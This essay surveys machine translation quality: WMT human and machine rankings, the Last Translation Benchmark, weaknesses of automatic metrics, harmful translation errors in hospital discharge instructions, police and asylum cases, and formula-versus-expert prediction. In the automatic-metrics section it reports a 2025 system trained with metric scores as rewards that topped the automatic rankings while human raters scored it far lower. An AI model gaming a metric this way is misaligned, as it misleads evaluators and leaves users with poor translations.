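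By 2018 Google Translate was using neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested it for *The Atlantic*. He gave it an English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. It also turned a German sentence saying that female scientists were out of the question into a claim that scientists did not question anyway. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed words without any idea of what they stood for.

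These examples are no longer good tests. By 2019 language models were correctly answering more than 90% of a standard set of puzzles modelled on Winograd's sentences. People have also quoted the originals with their answers for years, so a current model could get them right from memory. Texts new to the model give better evidence.

### Human and machine translation at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs the main annual comparison. Its organisers collect recent texts, gather translations from AI systems and professional translators, and have people rate them without treating the human version as the standard. In one rating method, annotators mark each error and its severity. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give the usual formula:

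penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

A paragraph with one major error and two minor ones therefore gets a penalty of 7.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked up where the human translation placed in the WMT rankings that used this method. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The pairs changed from year to year, but all three years included English to German. For that pair, two human translations came first and third in 2022, one came first in 2023, and two came sixth and ninth of 19 in 2024.

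A machine can outperform human translators and still make errors. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. Annotators also often disagree. Almaghout and colleagues report that when two professionals mark the same translations, only about half of the errors they mark overlap. Averaging over hundreds of passages smooths out much of this disagreement, but small differences in rank still mean little.

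For 2025 the organisers made the test harder by selecting news, speech and social media texts that a program predicted would be difficult. Annotators marked errors and then gave most translations a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group, meaning that no system was clearly better, for only six of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and in ten of those it did at least as well as the human translators. The results varied a good deal by language:

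| Language pair (2025) | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and little text to train on, which probably explains part of the pattern but not all of it, since people also won in Japanese. In English to Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, but the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so the result is close to meaningless.

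Kocmi and colleagues also warn that the work of WMT's professional translators may not get the checks that a sworn translation for a court would. A system that beats them has therefore not necessarily beaten the best human translation. In specialised tests the same year, the strongest systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, technical terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender, the problem in Hofstadter's French example.

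People came out ahead again in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results from the ratings that the organisers released. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first among 44 entries across 16 language pairs. Machine drafts that people corrected ranked eighth if every passage counted equally, but second if every document did. Human translations existed for only six of the pairs, so their averages may not be strictly comparable with those of systems that translated into more languages.

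The test had also changed. According to the WMT26 task description (2026), systems have to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone or a given glossary, and annotators judge spoken material against the original video. Systems received machine-made transcripts that contained errors, but they could also use the video. Human translations from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else, according to Kanojia and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on documents that came with a video or screenshot and 88.6 on text-only documents. These figures cover different languages, so they cannot be subtracted from each other, but they suggest that machines' scores fall most when the context is outside the text. A system that works only from a transcript with a misheard word lacks information that anyone watching the video has.

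The newest models translate plain text very well. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly solved and the 2026 test as significantly harder. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent scored newer models on the text of the 2026 test, using two language models as judges. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 92.6 out of 100, Qwen 3.8 Max 91.3, GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. The judges were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself and an older Qwen model, but a separate judge from OpenAI also ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max as the top two. The comparison did not include a human translation, so it does not show whether these models now translate better than people.

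Good averages can also hide frequent errors. Across 5,000 real-world samples, Tencent found at least one inaccuracy in 56% of its previous translation model's outputs. It reports that the new version cut the share of outputs with mistranslations by 43%, but that still leaves many.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

When most systems score well on ordinary texts, it is hard to tell from an average where they still go wrong. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) therefore built the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of 3,456 examples, in 109 languages, that leading systems translate badly. Nearly all are short texts, averaging 19 words, and the rest are images, audio or video.

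Contributors entered a source text and wrote a correct translation of it, and a website then showed them translations by up to ten systems. After looking at the errors, they wrote one or more rules that any good translation should satisfy. A language model checked every translation against every rule. The site accepted an example only if the contributor's own translation passed and all but two of the systems (eight of ten, where ten were available) broke at least one rule. Another contributor who knew both languages then checked that the errors were significant and that an expert translator could have avoided them.

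One example is translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. English "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, "sestra", is feminine and also means "sister". The nurses must be men because they hold a men's record, so the translator needs another word. The contributor used "zdravotníci", a masculine word for medical workers. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote "sestry", the plural of "sestra".

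All three systems translated "men's world record" correctly, so their output contained the clue. The error looks like a shortcut. "Sestra" is a good translation in most texts that mention nurses, so a system that always uses it will rarely be wrong.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 text-only examples, selected partly for difficulty. A model passed an example only if its translation satisfied all the example's rules. They also had 22 people fluent in both languages rate translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

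| Translator | Examples passed | Human rating, rules hidden | Human rating, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.8% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | not rated | not rated |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.6% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Gemini's benchmark results don't show that it gets most translations wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 ordinary sentences are mistranslated by at least eight of the ten systems, and that Gemini mistranslates six of those 10 and nothing else. It would score 40% on a benchmark made from the 10 sentences and 99.4% on the full 1,000. Contributors who were looking for failures needed about ten attempts for each example that qualified. Some of their examples are also contrived, such as a sentence without vowels that has to stay without vowels in German.

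The human score needs the same caution. An example entered the collection only if its human translation passed, which guaranteed a score near 100%. The same person also wrote both the translation and the rules. The independent ratings are stronger evidence that people did better on these examples, but they show a much smaller lead when the rules are hidden, about four points over Gemini.

Selection does not explain everything. Contributors never saw translations by 19 of the 29 models, so they could not have picked examples to defeat those models specifically. Yet the best of the 19, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 19.3%. Different systems evidently tend to fail on the same sentences, so asking a second model for a translation is a weaker check than it seems, because both models may write "sestry" where it is wrong.

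The results do not cover GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The only Claude models in the table are Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the scores probably understate what the best models of December 2026 can do.

### Noticing the problem and solving it

Models might fail these examples because they cannot solve the problem or because they do not detect it. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by giving models the rules along with the source text. The models passed 7.2% of the examples on average without any rules, and 12.9% when they first had to write their own, in effect predicting what might go wrong. They passed 89.8% with the contributors' rules.

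The paper's interpretation is that models can handle these difficulties but are poor at recognising them. Some examples fit this very well. "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" is Italian for "How do you say 'formaggio' in English?" Most models translated every word and produced "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. These models could translate "formaggio" but did not recognise that the word has to stay in Italian for the question to make sense. Similarly, a Korean shopkeeper who calls an elderly customer "grandmother" is being polite, but most models wrote "Grandma", as if the customer were a relative.

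Many of the rules, however, contain the answer. One rule for a French example says that "mon pain", literally "my bread", is slang for "my crush". A model that did not know the slang could pass by copying the rule, which would show only that it can follow instructions. Even the rule for the nurses says that they are men and that "sestra" is wrong, so the model does not have to work out either point. What models could achieve by noticing more must therefore be lower than 89.8%.

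How much lower depends on how many of the examples require facts that the models lack. Zouhar and colleagues labelled the source of difficulty in each example, mostly with the help of a language model. About 30% of the labels concern knowledge from outside the language, such as slang, cultural references and social conventions. The others include words with several meanings, metaphors, wordplay and words that look alike in two languages. Models probably lack the necessary fact in many examples from the first group and have it in many from the second, but the labels can't confirm this, because a model can have learned a piece of slang and still fail to use it.

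A better experiment would use hints that point to the difficulty without resolving it, such as "check the gender of 'nurse'". If models then passed most of the examples, the problem would be that they fail to notice the difficulty. The low score with self-written rules shows only that a general instruction to look for trouble does not help much. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", a findings paper on specialist vocabulary that Machine Translate lists in the WMT26 programme, suggests something similar in its title.

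People also miss these problems. When the fluent raters saw the rules, the human contributors' lead over Gemini grew from about four points to 23. Either the raters had overlooked some errors until they read the rules, or they had noticed them and thought them unimportant. Zouhar and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since raters and contributors can reasonably disagree about how much a point matters. But a quick reader could easily miss the error about the nurses, which a careful reader would probably not consider trivial.

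This is a narrower weakness than the one Bar-Hillel predicted. He thought that no computer could have the everyday knowledge that translation requires, but current models have a great deal of it and usually apply it. They tend to go wrong when a word has one translation that is nearly always right, but a clue elsewhere in the sentence rules it out. So the claim that these systems fail when context matters is too broad, because context matters in almost every sentence and the models usually handle it.

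The people who most need a translation are the least able to prevent the remaining failures. A user who speaks both languages can tell the model that the nurses are men, but someone who speaks no Czech has no reason to mention it, since the English sentence is clear to them. Doctors and lawyers who depend on a translation face the same problem, and a mistake in their work can do real harm.

### Automatic quality scores

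Having people rate every translation is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics. Many of these compare a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. The older metric chrF counts the short strings of characters the two share. Newer metrics, such as xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some metrics use no reference and compare the output with the source text.

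Kim and colleagues tested what happens to a score when the reference is wrong. They took human-corrected translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean and damaged them in seven ways, for instance by adding typing errors, reversing a negation or swapping names. "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" might become "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". If h is a system's output, r the correct reference and r′ the damaged one, a metric M fails whenever

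M(h, r′) > M(h, r)

that is, whenever the same output gets a better score against the wrong reference than against the right one. For swapped names, this happened in the following shares of cases:

| Metric | All cases | Cases with the fewest names swapped |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 100% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 98% |
| UniTE | 65% | 77% |
| xCOMET | 27% | 38% |
| MetricX | 23% | 30% |

None of the metrics reliably caught swapped names, and the two best metrics performed worst when few names were swapped. This matters because real references that contain a wrong name usually contain just one. The swaps also reversed the order in up to eight of the 36 head-to-head comparisons between nine translation systems.

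The chrF figures are strange. Changing a name that the output has right should reduce the number of shared characters, yet chrF rose by 43 points on average. GPT-5.5 made the swaps and may also have reworded the sentences in ways that happened to match the systems' output more closely. The xCOMET and MetricX results are less extreme and easier to believe. Kim and colleagues changed names in the reference, not in the system's output, so they did not directly measure how often a metric would miss a wrong name in a translation that someone was about to use.

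Metrics can also miss much larger errors. When Kanojia and colleagues used reference-free metrics to choose the best of several machine translations, 145 of the 3,277 chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The text was fluent and often matched the meaning of the source, which was apparently enough for a high score. The group fixed this with a program that identifies languages, but the remaining scores were still a poor measure of quality. MetricX rated a small translation model, TranslateGemma, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but human raters gave the chosen TranslateGemma translations an average of 54.1, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini.

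The problem gets worse when developers train a system to score well on a metric. In 2025 the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT used xCOMET and a language model's ratings as rewards in training. Kocmi and colleagues report that the system came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but considerably lower in the human ranking. In English to Egyptian Arabic, it came first on the automatic metrics, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100.

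Language models are now the best automatic judges of ordinary translations. In the official WMT26 comparison, as *Hy-MT3* reports it, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 0.83 agreement with human ratings, compared with 0.75 for chrF and 0.68 for xCOMET. But Almaghout and colleagues found that the language models they tested often missed minor errors and translations into the wrong variety of a language. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that ranked human corrections of machine drafts first on average and translations written from scratch around thirteenth, whereas human raters ranked the translations from scratch first. The judge may have marked translators down for moving away from the structure of the source text, which good translators often do deliberately.

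Zouhar and colleagues had six language models rate translations on the Last Translation Benchmark without seeing the rules. All six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher average than the human contributors, although Gemini had broken at least one rule in more than half of the examples. When given the rules, all six rated the human translations far higher. A judge that does not infer that the nurses are men has no basis for marking "sestry" as an error, so it tends to miss the same mistakes as the system it is judging.

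## Machine translation in hospitals, courts and immigration cases

A patient who leaves an emergency department usually takes home a page of instructions about their diagnosis, their medicines and when to come back. Doctors write part of the page for each patient, so the hospital cannot translate that part in advance. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 such pages (647 sentences) through Google Translate. Translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians judged whether each sentence had kept its content and how much harm a mistake could do.

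Google Translate translated 92% of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Fifteen of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) contained mistakes that could have caused significant harm. Patients act on the whole page, and those 50 Chinese sentences could have affected up to half of the 100 pages. The researchers deliberately included many pages with medication changes, where harmful mistakes were more common, so an average page was probably safer.

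One page told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. Doctors use "hold" to mean "stop taking for now", but the Spanish version told the patient to keep the medicine and the Chinese version told them to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Other errors came from doctors' typing mistakes. An English reader who sees "low back stain" will guess that the doctor meant "strain", but Google Translate translated "stain" literally. In both languages, a spelling or grammar mistake multiplied the odds of a wrong translation by about 2.6.

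### Newer systems and more languages

The 2019 figures are for a version of Google Translate that is long out of date, and the study had no human translations for comparison. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later tested ChatGPT-4 and a newer Google Translate on emergency instructions. Both systems translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate, especially in Chinese and Russian, and the potential for harm was 6% or lower.

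Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) added a comparison with professional translators in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They divided 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections, which professionals and an AI system each translated into four languages. Other translators then scored each section from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had translated it. The AI system averaged 2.98 for fluency and the professionals 3.90, but the differences between languages were much larger. The table shows how often the scorers found an error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

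| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professionals | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

For whole sets of Spanish instructions, the difference of eight against four could easily be chance. More surprisingly, more than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions contained at least one such error. Comparing a machine with a flawless human translator sets a standard that this hospital's translators did not meet.

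The Chinese results look much worse than those of Kong and colleagues, partly because the two studies counted different things. If a system gets 90% of sentences right and its errors fall at random, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain a mistake (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The studies also used different systems. The Seattle hospital used Azure AI Translator, a network built only for translation. Its language staff had preferred Azure to a large language model in a trial with two instructions per language, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content. The study therefore provides little evidence about language models.

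In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 20 short texts in six languages. They compared its translations with those by professional translators and with GPT-4o drafts that professionals had corrected. The 42 raters were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers. For overall quality in Armenian, they gave GPT-4o 2.4 out of 5, the professionals 3.6 and the corrected drafts 3.9. In Bengali, GPT-4o and the professionals scored about the same, at 3.6 and 3.5, although Bengali is usually counted among the languages with little digital text. A hospital therefore can't reliably predict how well a system will translate a language without testing it in that language.

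Across all six languages, the raters preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and the professional translations 28.4% of the time. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. The Somali results warrant some caution, because GPT-4o's Somali drafts were among its worst, yet the editors spent only 3.9 minutes on each text, and the linguists rated the corrected drafts below professional translations for completeness and fluency. The editors may have left too many errors uncorrected, though the study did not test this.

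The most encouraging results are in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real instructions. Two physicians and two interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion", but the team decided it was an acceptable regional variant. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success for ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations, but found some in those by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot.

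A test that finds no harmful errors does not show that the rate is zero. If a system makes a harmful error in a share p of its translations, the chance of seeing none in n translations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

as the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open. For the 100 Spanish instructions, p is about 3%. Wu and colleagues used four instructions in three languages, which makes 12 translations by ChatGPT-4, so the true rate there could be as high as 22%.

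The language models that produced these translations all date from 2024 or earlier. Their error rates are poor estimates for the models a hospital could buy in December 2026, which translate ordinary text much better. The differences in error rates between languages have probably lasted longer, because they reflect how much training text exists in each language.

### Missed context and scarce data

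Google Translate mistranslated "Hold the kidney medicine" into Spanish and Chinese, two languages with an enormous amount of text. It had plenty of examples of "hold" but chose the wrong sense. In languages with less text, a system may never have learned the right word. The two kinds of error can look alike, but they need different remedies.

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, tested Google Translate on 500 medical sentences each for Amharic and Tigrinya, which are spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Native speakers judged 46.6% of the translated messages from doctors to patients inadequate, and 38.5% of the translated general health information. The researchers chose sentences to get a wide range of errors, so these are not the rates a clinic would see.

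Some of the errors are alarming. In Tigrinya, "antibiotics" consistently came out as "insecticide", so one patient would have read that the hospital was sending them home with oral insecticide. In Amharic, a plan to "wean down" a medication became a plan to cut off breasts. An instruction to take amoxicillin lost the name of the drug but kept the dose. In a warning to call the doctor after a weight gain of 5 pounds, the figure became 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

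The researchers then tried two remedies that left Google Translate itself unchanged. They either had a language model rewrite the English in plainer words before translation, or used Google Translate to translate the English into Arabic and then into Tigrinya. The results help to separate the two causes of error. Google Translate had translated "adhesion", a band of scar tissue, as a word for glue, and rewriting it as "tissue bands" fixed the problem. In a sentence for a patient, it had translated "progressing", said of a disease, as "improving", and translating through Arabic corrected this. Both errors came from ambiguous English, and removing the ambiguity was enough to fix them. But neither remedy fixed the translation of "antibiotics" as "insecticide", because the system lacked the Tigrinya word.

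Scarce training data also produces mistakes that look like failures to use context. In Amharic translations, "stool" became a small chair and "mass" became a collection. A human reader would work out both meanings from context, but Nigatu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained these words mainly in their everyday senses. A system can't use the surrounding sentence to choose a meaning it has never learned.

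A doctor can prevent some context errors by writing "stop taking" instead of "hold", and Khoong and colleagues advise avoiding jargon and colloquial English. Plain writing does not fix the insecticide error, which requires a glossary of medical terms, more training data or a person who speaks Tigrinya. Automatic rewriting can also introduce errors. The language model turned "stump" into "remaining part of your hand", although the original did not specify which limb the patient had lost.

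Scarce data affects language models too. Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, worked with the hospital's translators on a small test of ChatGPT and Google Translate. The translators saw the translated phrases without the English, so they could not fill in the intended meaning. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, both systems produced nonsense and made-up words.

### Can doctors spot a harmful error?

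A doctor using machine translation may have to decide whether to give a patient a text that the doctor can't read. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to make that decision. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and said for each whether they would give the translation to a patient and how confident they were. Three bilingual physicians had already judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate risk of harm. That share is far higher than usual because the researchers had looked for difficult sentences.

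The participants first decided with no help. Then 30 of them saw a label from a program that estimates translation quality, and the other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google turned the Chinese into English again. These are the shares who made the right decision on four of the risky sentences:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
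| Restarting epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Starting two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |

Back-translation helped because it showed the errors in a language the physicians could read. The quality labels were often too favorable, and two of the nine risky translations were labeled as consistent with the original.

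The labels were still better for decisions overall. The researchers scored each decision as +c/5 if it was right and −c/5 if it was wrong, where c is the physician's confidence from 1 to 5. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average score rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 in the label group, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 in the back-translation group. Physicians who saw back-translations did better than the label group on bad translations but worse on good ones. A back-translation can be awkward solely because of how the text was translated back, and a doctor who rejects a good translation may leave the patient with nothing to read.

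Back-translation can also hide an error. If a system has wrongly learned that a Tigrinya word for insecticide means "antibiotic", it could translate that word back as "antibiotic", and the doctor would see a perfect match.

Hospitals that choose a system by its automatic scores run a similar risk. Lammert (2026), in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, describes a University of Colorado study that compared such scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations by language models. The scores often failed to reflect wrong medication instructions, omitted warnings about when to return, and mistakes about negation or urgency. One of the researchers gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food". Most of the words still match, so a score based on shared words barely falls.

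### Police and courts

Courts and police use translations as evidence of what somebody said or agreed to. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic. According to ProPublica, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and the company later apologised. Israeli police arrested the man, and *Haaretz* reported at the time that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post beforehand. Any Arabic speaker could have caught the error in seconds, so the failure to check the translation was as much to blame as the software's mistake. The police released him after a few hours, once they realised the mistake. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, counts the arrest among harms that have already happened.

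In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search his car. The driver appeared to agree, and the trooper found drugs. Google had translated the question as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I find the car?". "Buscar" is the right translation of "search" in many sentences, but Spanish uses "registrar" for searching a car or a house. The judge ruled that the driver had not clearly consented, and excluded the drugs from the evidence. Spanish data is plentiful, so this was a context error of the same type as "hold".

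Lawyers now also submit machine translations. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses a British immigration case involving a witness letter translated by ChatGPT. The case raised the questions of how much weight such a letter deserves and what lawyers should check before they file it. If nobody can vouch for the translation, the judge may give the letter less weight, which can hurt the person relying on it even when the translation is accurate.

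### Asylum claims

An asylum decision often depends on whether the applicant tells the same story each time, so a small translation error can look like a lie. Above the Law (2023) describes a Pashto speaker whose claim was rejected after an automatic tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, which then did not match her spoken account of who had been with her. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* dates the incident to 2020 and treats the tool's role as an allegation. Pashto distinguishes "I" from "we", so the error probably came from the tool's poor handling of Pashto rather than from ambiguity in her words.

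Another applicant, a survivor of domestic violence, said that "mi jefe" had abused her. The phrase literally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers use it for their father. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* says that the authorities first denied her asylum after an AI system translated the phrase as "my boss". That translation is usually right, so this looks like a context error. It changed her claim from abuse within the family to abuse at work.

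Nobody seems to know how common such cases are. TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* quotes the founder of Respond Crisis Translation, who said that one of its translators had met problems caused by machine translation in 40% of his Afghan cases. That is one person's estimate, it covers only cases that had reached an organisation that helps people with language problems, and the problems may not have changed the decisions. The true rate could also be higher than known cases suggest, because an applicant who can't read English can't tell that the statement says "we", and a refusal letter may blame the inconsistency without mentioning the translation.

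### What people get otherwise

Most of the medical studies compare machines with professional translators, but many patients never get a professional translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) note in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that many hospitals have no arrangement for written translation. Martos and colleagues report that where hospitals do have one, a translation can arrive within two hours in exceptional circumstances but more often takes several days, by which time the patient should already be taking the medicine.

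Most of that delay must come from arranging the work, because the professionals in the study by Brewster and colleagues needed only about 17 minutes to translate each text. Correcting a machine draft instead might save ten minutes, but the patient won't get the page that evening unless the hospital has somebody available to correct it. The choice between human and machine is also less clear than it used to be. Li, Zhou and colleagues paid an accredited service for the reference translations in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, and the service's Arabic version began as a machine draft.

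For conversation, the usual substitute for an interpreter is a relative or staff member who speaks some of the language. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, reviews evidence that professional interpreters do better than these helpers and most digital tools in complex situations. He also cites an analysis of many studies that found patients who did not share a language with staff were more likely to return to the emergency department or be readmitted. The difference was smaller where patients had verified access to an interpreter. This evidence strongly supports hiring interpreters, but it does not show whether a patient without one is better off with a current translation system or with a relative or staff member.

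Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 study, said that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all", according to Kurtzman of the University of California, San Francisco. For the Spanish and Chinese pages she is probably right on average, but whether a particular translation is better than nothing depends on what its errors would make the patient do. A patient with nothing to read might well have kept taking the kidney medicine anyway, so the Chinese mistranslation would have left them no worse off. If an interpreter had just told them to stop, the same page would have contradicted the correct advice. Khoong and colleagues recommend also giving patients the English text and a warning that the translation may be wrong. A pharmacist or a bilingual neighbour can then compare the two versions.

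For asylum seekers, it is harder to weigh machine translation against having no translation. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, reports that detained applicants must fill in a complicated form entirely in English, and that judges have ordered people returned to the countries they fled because they could not fill it in. Machine translation may be their only way to make a claim. However, a judge can see that a blank answer is incomplete but has no reason to question a fluent sentence with the wrong pronoun.

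## When prediction works without understanding

For about a century, researchers have been testing whether a system must understand a subject before anyone can rely on its judgements about it. They have used formulas too simple to understand anything, and the formulas have done surprisingly well. The argument for caution depends on the assumption that understanding is necessary, which seems obvious when a translation turns antibiotics into insecticide.

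### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as age, offence and work history, and counted those that experts would consider favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

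Prison psychiatrists also made predictions about the parolees. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

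Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 comparisons of statistical and expert prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. Meehl called a prediction clinical if an expert combined the facts in their head, and mechanical if a fixed procedure combined them. The facts could be of any kind. For example, a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 items, many of them impressions formed by psychiatric staff. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatrists correctly predicted 52% and 49%. The staff's observations were evidently useful, but a fixed rule combined them better than the psychiatrists did.

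Extra information did not necessarily help the experts either. In a 1943 study, an equation predicted students' first-year college grades from their school grades and one aptitude score. Counsellors had both, plus further tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

William Grove and colleagues later analysed 136 studies. They counted a win for either the formula or the expert only if the difference was fairly large, such as 60% accuracy against 50%. The formula won in 64 studies, the expert won in eight, and the difference was too small to count in the other 64. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and more experienced experts did hardly any better against it.

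*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a smaller advantage for statistical methods, "somewhat greater accuracy". Recht reports that 52% of the review's 48 most rigorous comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the practitioner.

Doctors do better in some comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No rule in its comparisons both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than doctors did. This conflicts less with Grove's results than it seems to, since nearly half of his studies were also draws. But it does mean that a formula won't necessarily beat a doctor at diagnosis just because formulas beat psychiatrists at predicting parole.

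### Why average scores favour formulas

Recht, a computer scientist, argues that the scoring method largely settles the contest in advance. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that a parolee will reoffend, and y is 1 if he does and 0 if he does not. A common measure of error is the Brier score, (p − y)². Now take all the parolees whose recorded facts are identical, and let q be the share of them who reoffend. If the forecaster gives each of them the same p, the average error is

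q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero only when p = q, so the best prediction for each man is the reoffending rate of the whole group.

Drawing distinctions between people makes predictions worse unless the distinctions are informative. If 30% of a group reoffend, a formula that gives everyone a 0.3 probability of reoffending has an average squared error of 0.21. Suppose a parole officer instead gives half the group 0.1 and the other half 0.5, based on hunches unrelated to who reoffends. The officer's predictions also average 0.3, but their average squared error is 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25.

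The argument holds only if there is a short list of possible outcomes, the facts are in a form that a machine can read, and the formula and the expert have the same facts. The future must also resemble the past, because nobody knows q in advance and the formula has to estimate it from old cases. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades even though they go out of date within years.

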